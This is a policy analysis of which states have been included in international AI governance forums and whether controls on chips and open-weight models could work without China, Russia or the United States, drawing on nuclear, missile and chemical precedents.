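The sum also works only if harm rises and falls with the amount of capability left uncontrolled. This is roughly true of conventional weapons, because an army with half as many shells can do less damage, but not of a capability that lets a single holder cause the whole harm. Petropoulos gives the example of an AI model good enough at biology to help somebody create a new pathogen. An agreement that covered 98 per cent of the world's computing power would offer little protection if a developer with the other 2 per cent built and released that model.

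When a single state holds enough to do the damage alone, the exact size of its share doesn't matter. The outcome depends on the probability that every holder shows restraint. Suppose there are nine other holders, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all nine comply is 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. If the tenth state is admitted and has a 50 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 19 per cent. If it is excluded and nothing restrains it, the chance that all ten show restraint is zero.

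Inclusion is then better whenever it makes the state more likely to comply, however small the state's share, as long as the weakened rules still forbid the dangerous act. If they don't, a state can follow the rules and still cause the harm. Members could reasonably concede a good deal on other subjects to keep that prohibition.

But 19 per cent is still a poor chance, and most of the danger in this example comes from the nine states that nobody proposed to exclude. Petropoulos's remark about the least cautious developer therefore supports inviting China, but also implies that an agreement would need nearly every capable state, that each would have to be very likely to comply, and that governments should prepare defences in case one does not.

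Exclusion can prevent this kind of harm only if the other states can stop the excluded state from acquiring the capability at all. Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy of denying China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access depends on this. If the denial works, one fewer state will have the capability. If it only delays the state, the members gain time but will face the same choice again, with a state that has learned to manage without them.

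## Who has been let into international talks on AI?

In 2023 Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting at Bletchley Park. Governments have since set up several other forums on AI, some open to every country and others only to the founding government's partners.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain invited China to its AI safety summit even though the press had reported in September 2023 that police had arrested a researcher in the British parliament on suspicion of spying for China. Prosecutors dropped the case two years later. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation by arguing that Britain could not protect its people from the risks of AI if it shut out one of the leading countries in the field, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

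Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) notes that some of the criticism came from Rishi Sunak's own Conservative Party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him a week before the summit and asked him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed there, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, and that the same concerns had led Britain to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, according to Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023) reports that critics also spoke of appeasement.

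The Huawei comparison is weak, because a summit delegate can't read or cut off a country's phone traffic, as a company whose equipment carries it might be able to. Truss's prediction about compliance was a more serious objection.

Sunak answered his critics in a speech on 26 October, saying that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China had accepted the invitation by then, but he could not say for certain that its officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

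China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries, including Ukraine, and the European Union. Russia was absent. The signatories acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. On the second day, Sunak brought together a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which agreed on testing new models before release. Britain had included China in the general discussion but left it out of this more practical agreement.

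### What happened after the summit

Nobody can say whether Truss was right about China's compliance, because the declaration set no specific limits. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. This is a little evidence against her, since a government willing to sign anything and then ignore it would have had no reason not to sign.

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address national security. Britain had invited China to an earlier summit, and the dispute over that invitation was less than 16 months old.

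The invitation did Sunak little political harm. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill's assessment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded soon afterwards that he had ridden out the controversy. But China's presence brought no promise to limit anything, so supporters of the invitation can point to little more than a signature and a precedent for talking.

Governments were more selective about technical work. At the time of the summit, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched a network of such institutes. China was not a founder, even though the Bletchley signatories had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research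 network.

Two reasons for China's absence are plausible. First, China had no single equivalent institute at the time, and several Chinese organisations formed a joint counterpart only in February 2025. Second, specialists who test whether a model can help to build a weapon or break into a computer network learn things that a rival could use. Neither reason depends on China having broken an earlier agreement.

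### The military AI summit

Spain hosted the third summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed a list of 20 non-binding principles. The signatories affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

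The United States and China were among about 60 states that endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the text of the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In 2026 the United States, under a new president, declined as well. The hosts had reportedly left Russia out of the 2023 summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, but the United States and China were free to sign in 2026 and chose not to.

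The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like common restraints but fears being the only one to observe them. That could explain why a major military power would refuse a binding limit. It is a less convincing reason for refusing non-binding principles, because some of them, such as testing weapons properly, would benefit an army whatever its rivals did.

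### The UN dialogue

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, regardless of their records or their relations with a host. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together every member state, along with companies, academics and campaign groups.

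The United States took part but did not send a senior politician. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. The American government had already shown its doubts about the UN's role in February, when it voted against the General Assembly's appointment of a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The appointment passed by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

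According to the panel's first report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. Suppose members wanted to limit this computing power, and each of the two countries had an even chance of complying if included but would accept no limit if left out. By the same calculation as for missiles or chips earlier, the others could accept rules up to 8 per cent weaker to include China, and up to 60 per cent weaker to include the United States. Coverage would therefore fall most if the United States were left out, though nobody has tried to exclude it.

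The dialogue, which has universal membership, has not yet produced any limits. In the consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Several participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues welcomed the chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, but others found the talks abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

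### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States has put more effort into a group of its own. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, the metals used in many electronic components. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including Argentina, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates.

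Membership in Pax Silica has some practical benefits. The State Department plans to fund a system for certifying where chips and minerals come from and moving them through customs faster. It would start with a trial in Panama and could extend to other members. China is not a member. Because Pax Silica is partly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies, admitting China would make little sense even if it had a clean record.

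The group extends beyond democracies and America's military allies. Kazakhstan, which has a defence pact with Russia, joined in June. It also has large mineral deposits, so what a country can supply evidently matters as well as its political alignment.

China has been building the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* lists Russia among the founders. The United States is not a member. The organisation is due to have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

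Two months before the signing, Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institution. The 29 signatures show that some governments have since backed it. But China also leads a looser UN group on AI capacity-building, with about 80 members, counting countries and UN bodies. Many governments willing to attend China's seminars have therefore not joined its new organisation.

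The organisation would undermine the UN, and become a rival in the sense used here, if China tried to move decisions out of the UN and into it. But China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and Basu expects China to use the organisation to agree positions with its partners before promoting them at the UN. Western governments prepare common positions in the G7 in much the same way.

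Basu also criticizes the United States. One aim of its national AI plan is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, but in January 2026 it left two of the bodies where governments discuss digital rights and help one another with cybersecurity, so it can no longer counter Chinese influence there. Basu thinks most developing countries would rather work with both powers than choose between them.

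### How the autonomous weapons talks failed

The most important AI talks that include Russia, China and the United States concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. All three countries belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Each of the convention's protocols is a treaty on one kind of weapon, and supporters of new rules wanted to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

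They had reason to expect some progress in 2026. By November 2025, 46 states had said that the existing draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, an article by Stop Killer Robots, the main group campaigning for a treaty. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, an expert group adopted its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the official presiding over a later preparatory meeting said that the experts had agreed on a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning that they had not agreed whether it should be legally binding.

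The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Later that week, most participating states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed.

| Stage | Wording on the table | Effect |
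|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the negotiations and the treaty in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | Still a protocol, but mainly restating current law |
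| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption | A treaty no longer the expected result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left open |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | No commitment to negotiate or to ban anything |

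The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any party could block that. States could also spend years on the text and end up with a political declaration.

Løvold says Russia and the United States both weakened the text during the week, as they had weakened the expert group's report in September. Only Russia made the final objections he describes, to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". He supports a treaty, and delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors, so his account may leave out some of what the two governments said in their defence. Other opponents of a treaty may have kept quiet because Russia was objecting for them.

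Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates suspected a bargaining tactic, since a diplomat who says he lacks instructions can refuse a concession without arguing against it. Russia had explained its position more openly in November 2024, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate accused the resolution's supporters of pursuing an "unacceptable goal" and of trying to undermine existing work. Russia has long maintained that the subject belongs in the consensus forum in Geneva, where it then used the consensus rule to prevent negotiations.

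The United States, like Russia, had argued before the conference that existing law was sufficient. That position is consistent with the changes to the text on Thursday and Friday, when delegates replaced a plan for new rules with one that would mainly clarify old ones. The argument has some basis, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. Supporters of a treaty answer that these general rules do not specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that chooses its own targets.

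The majority made so many concessions because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the states most able to build these weapons. But by Saturday morning the majority had given up the deadline, the treaty and the prohibitions, and neither country had accepted any limit in return. Pakistan had said on Tuesday that the conference would decide the convention's credibility. Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did.

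The other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could not have kept Russia out, because every state that has joined the convention may take part in its meetings. In November 2024, Russia itself agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The other states met informally instead.

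### Direct talks between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also held their own talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

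Trump and Xi met at the White House the same week and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and that the White House said it would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

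Both sides could take these modest steps without trusting each other much, because a government can warn of an accident or describe how it tests a model without opening a data centre to inspectors. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After another meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day Bessent said the two leaders also wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But on the same day that Bessent spoke, by Løvold's account, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to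 weaken a text on autonomous weapons. The United States was apparently willing to state the principle to China but not to negotiate a treaty about it with everyone else.

Russia is not part of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Andrei Sidorov, a Russian historian, told the Russian broadcaster Vesti in September that the two countries were inviting nobody else because they led the world in AI. He regretted this and thought Russia should take part. His explanation is one commentator's view, but it fits the panel's figures on computing power.

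Russia did gain a place in wider talks when Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The three governments had tried for weeks to agree on an agenda that included AI in the nuclear field, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*. Putin said afterwards that they had discussed the threats from AI. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

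The same declaration included a pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, and Trump spoke at the summit of protecting sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations" like that court, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). None of the three countries is a member of the court. Their attitude to it did not keep any of them out of the talks, because they had chosen the participants themselves.

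### Record, alignment or choice

| Forum | Who may take part | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | States that Britain invited | Absent | Signed | Signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Governments the members accept | Outside | Outside | Founder |
| Military AI summit, 2026 | States the hosts invited | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
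| UN dialogue, 2026 | All 193 UN members | Took part | Took part | Took part at a low level |
| Pax Silica | Partners the United States accepts | Outside | Outside | Leader |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that sign its founding agreement | Founder | Leader | Outside |
| Autonomous weapons talks | All parties to the convention | Party | Party | Party |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two governments | Outside | Member | Member |

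A state's past conduct has rarely decided whether it takes part in international talks on AI. The clearest exception is Russia, which was reportedly excluded from the 2023 military AI summit because of its invasion of Ukraine rather than its behaviour in an international body. In the same year, Truss argued for excluding China because of its record, but Sunak rejected the argument.

Political alignment explains more of the exclusions than states' records do. If records mattered most, the United States, which has left dozens of international organisations, would have had trouble joining Pax Silica or the network of institutes. Instead, it leads Pax Silica and, as a co-founder of the network, did not have to apply to join it. But alignment does not explain every case, such as Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica.

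Many of the most important absences were voluntary. The United States and China attended the military AI summit but chose not to sign. The United States also refused to sign in Paris and sent only an adviser to address the UN dialogue. In those cases the other governments did not have to decide whether to admit anyone. They could only offer weaker terms, as the majority did in Geneva, or go ahead without the state that refused.

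Participation in the Super Intelligence Dialogue is based on AI capability. The United States regards China as its main rival and has accused it of breaking promises on missiles and nuclear exports, but chose China as its partner because no other country could match its influence over the most advanced models. Capability can also explain Russia's absence, regardless of its record. Russia has few advanced chips and no leading AI company, so it has little to offer in an exchange of testing methods.

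## Would controls on AI chips and models work without the excluded state?

Governments that want to limit the most capable AI can try to control the models themselves or the chips that train and run them. Chips are physical goods, and a handful of companies in a few friendly countries make the best ones, so a group without China could control sales of advanced chips for some years. It could not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models as files that anyone can copy. Leaving Russia out would make little difference to either kind of control, while a chip agreement without the United States would barely be possible.

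### Who makes advanced chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each of these companies has at least 80 per cent of the world market for its step. The three largest makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running, have more than 60 per cent of that market.

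Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If all five countries refuse a buyer, it cannot get the same product elsewhere, which is what the nuclear suppliers were trying to achieve.

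The chip suppliers also have an advantage that the nuclear suppliers lacked. Russia and China sold reactors, so buyers would have had an alternative to a nuclear group that excluded them. Neither country exports chips or chipmaking machines as good as the best Western ones. The controls can also be narrow enough that officials would not have to license ordinary electronics. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

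The arrangement also has weak points. Taiwan is outside all four export-control groups because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it has to take part through its own laws. China can retaliate against its exclusion by restricting the critical minerals that chipmakers need, though Pax Silica is partly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies. The United States cannot run the controls alone, because it does not make ASML's machines. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that it must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

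### How much computing power China has

In the inclusion model, members could weaken the rules by up to about 8 per cent to bring China in, if there is an even chance that it complies (*p* = 0.5). This limit is based on the UN panel's estimate that China has 15 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers (*s* = 0.15), compared with 75 per cent for the United States.

The estimate is uncertain because its source, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), uses data that end in March 2025 and cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think the distribution in their data is broadly representative, but they warn that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, because companies rent computing power across borders.

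Other estimates of China's share differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 3 per cent of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a broader estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, out of roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. This estimate also includes foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent.

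| What is counted | China's share | Largest acceptable weakening if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | 5% | 3% |
| Owned and smuggled chips | 8% | 4% |
| Owned, smuggled and rented chips | About 13% | 7% |
| Known supercomputers located in China | 15% | 8% |

The second row is probably the most useful for a decision about membership. Rented chips are in other countries, whose governments can regulate them whether or not China joins, while only the Chinese government can regulate chips that have been smuggled into China.

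Even with the right share, the model treats *s* as fixed, although chip controls are meant to shrink it. If members admitted China and dropped the controls, they would be dealing with a larger share a few years later. A small share of the world total can also be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips of roughly that type. China therefore has ample computing power for several developers, so if a single developer can cause the harm, its percentage share is a poor measure of the danger.

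The same test gives very different results for Russia and the United States. In the panel's estimate, countries other than the United States and China have a combined 10 per cent of the computing power. If Russia had 1 per cent, members should accept rules at most 0.5 per cent weaker to include it. The United States has most of the computing power and designs most of the chips, so the others would have to accept its record of leaving agreements or go without a chip agreement.

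### How well the chip controls hold

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China's share of the world's AI computing power has since fallen, and by the end of 2025 Chinese companies together owned less of it than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The controls probably contributed, but American companies were also spending heavily on data centres, which would have reduced China's share anyway.

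China's own production is growing. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the past year as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, though this was partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. Chinese manufacturers also lack enough high-bandwidth memory to finish all the processors they could make. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the equipment controls make large-scale production more expensive and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them.

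Remote access is a bigger gap in the rules. Chinese companies can generally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres legally, though there are restrictions on certain users and uses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, which is from about a third to more than four times what China has at home. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The United States and its partners could require that without China's agreement, because the data centres are on their territory or belong to their companies.

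Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates from court cases and press reports that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time. In September 2026 Epoch AI also reported trade statistics consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Geopolitics of AI*).

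The controls leak badly but still have an effect. Even at the top of the range, smuggled chips would be about 8 per cent of the world total, far too few to close the gap with the United States. Chips also leak through third countries where companies resell or host them, so a chip group would do more to stop the leaks by recruiting those countries' governments than by admitting China.

American policy has been another source of uncertainty. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited imports of the chip. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, a new American rule requires exporters to certify that such sales will not reduce supplies to customers in the United States.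 That condition protects American buyers but places no obligation on China. The Dutch government is also harder to persuade to hold back ASML's machines while an American company sells China the chips that such machines help to make.

Whether China's absence matters depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to keep China behind, they don't require its consent, and they can succeed to the extent that suppliers stay united. If they are meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, they only delay the problem, because China already has enough chips to train advanced models and would have no obligation to test them.

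### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes making access to AI chips conditional on meeting safety standards. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standards for training the most advanced models and monitor whether states applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The NPT similarly lets its parties supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

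A member would regulate the largest training runs on its territory, apply the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. In return, it could import those chips in large numbers and would have some assurance that competitors were not attracting business with looser rules. Chips suit this bargain because they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a state cut off from them soon falls behind, even if it keeps the chips it has.

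Belfield would build the agreement up in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for passing the chip on legally, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. One would confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal, since a reply from farther away takes longer.
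4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the existing chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. But the agreement would not exclude China by name. A state that failed to qualify could change its practices and ask for a new assessment, whereas the controls in force when Belfield wrote offered China no such route. This is an advantage over a permanent ban because access would depend on conduct that monitors can check, and China's record in other institutions would not have to count.

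The offer Belfield proposed in 2024, chips in exchange for safety rules, has become less attractive to China. China can now expect to buy some advanced Nvidia chips without accepting any inspections, and Huawei supplies more of the rest. To trade chips for safety rules, the United States would have to stop allowing their sale on easier terms. It would also have to convince China that a future administration would honour the deal, which is difficult after its exit from the Iran nuclear agreement.

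China might also see the agreement as a way to make American superiority permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it expected the United States to keep its lead. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have not reached a comparable point in AI. Their agreement in November 2026 to exchange testing methods suggests some shared concern, but it falls far short of letting a common agency decide who may buy chips.

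Belfield acknowledges other objections. The agreement would divide states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, which large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent. It would reward smuggling and encourage rivals to build their own industries, although existing controls already do this. The scheme also depends on the best models continuing to need vast numbers of advanced chips. Withholding chips will achieve less if developers learn to do the same work with far fewer, or to spread training across many small sites.

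### Open-weight models

A company can keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, or it can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Models with published parameters are called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months.

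Copying a model costs almost nothing, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The United Nations panel says that developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use them or intervene to prevent misuse, and that users can remove the safeguards by training the models further. A closed model's developer can watch for suspicious requests and block customers, though the panel considers even these protections insufficient. Open-weight models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data abroad, and a small country can use one without fearing that a foreign company will cut off its access.

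A group without China can forbid its own companies, but not Chinese ones, to publish models with dangerous abilities. A ban on downloading the Chinese models would be very hard to enforce against someone who wanted one to commit a crime. Chinese models lag behind American ones, so when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, the group's members may have some months to repair software or improve screening of orders for genetic material before an open-weight model has the same ability.

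The risk also builds up over time because nobody can recall a published model. Suppose an excluded state's companies have a 10 per cent chance each year of releasing a model that makes some serious harm much easier. The chance of at least one such release within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If membership halved the annual risk to 5 per cent, the five-year risk would fall to 23 per cent. Inclusion would help a good deal in this example but still leave a substantial risk. These figures also omit developers elsewhere, including American companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which have published open-weight models too.

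Chip controls reduce this danger indirectly. They make it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to train new models, and they limit how many copies a user can run at once. They protect much better against large-scale misuse than against a single dangerous user, because running a million copies for a propaganda campaign requires a data centre, while getting one good answer about a pathogen does not.

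### China's draft controls on AI exports

China has begun to write its own AI export controls. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of them and would need permission to export the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

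The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The list would also include some methods for designing stacked AI chips. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as separating the transfer of technology from access to it. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

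The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. It would also simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology, AsiaOne reports. The exemption is sensible, because a government cannot usefully restrict something that people around the world have already downloaded. But it would leave the open-weight models now in circulation unrestricted, and it seems designed to let Chinese companies keep publishing.

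The United States came to a similar conclusion. In January 2025 it issued a rule that controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight ones. In May, before companies had to comply, a new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Both governments wanted to keep valuable technology from rivals without stopping their own companies from publishing models.

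China's commerce ministry said the draft export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes them as routine and not directed at any country. The prohibitions that Global Times lists are mostly meant to protect state data and a technological lead. They do not depend on whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, which an international safety agreement would need to cover.

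The draft still matters to whether China should be included. If the final rules require a licence, even a simplified one, before a company publishes a new model, Chinese officials could stop a dangerous release at the licensing stage. Through an agreement, other governments could ask them to test for certain abilities at that stage. China could run these tests without joining an agreement, just as it adopted much of the Missile Technology Control Regime's system without joining the regime, but other governments would then have no right to see the results.

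### Comparing AI with nuclear material, missiles and chemicals

Critics of nuclear analogies say AI is too different for them to be useful. Hatz lists their main reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison valuable, because it helps identify which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The differences are much larger for models than for chips.

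| Technology | Suppliers | Visibility | Ease of copying | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material and equipment | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item | High at large plants, and inspectors can measure material | Hard, and needs special plants | Mainly electricity, medicine and research |
| Missiles | Several dozen countries | High for large missiles and flight tests, low for small drones | Possible with drawings and a skilled industry | Space launch and civilian drones |
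| Toxic chemicals | Thousands of plants | Low from outside, but samples can show what a plant made | Fairly easy for a competent chemist with the ingredients | Very wide |
| Advanced AI chips | One to three companies at many steps | High for large data centres, low for single chips | Extremely hard | Very wide |
| AI models | A few leading developers, but anyone can pass on an open-weight model | Very low | Almost free | Very wide |

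Chips resemble nuclear equipment in the ways that matter most to a supplier group, and they have even fewer suppliers. The closest precedent for leaving China out is CoCom, whose members admitted Russia to the successor group because it exported too many arms to exclude. The case for including China would likewise become much stronger if it began exporting chips good enough to train advanced models, because buyers refused by Western suppliers could then buy from China. For now, China needs most of the chips it makes for its own use.

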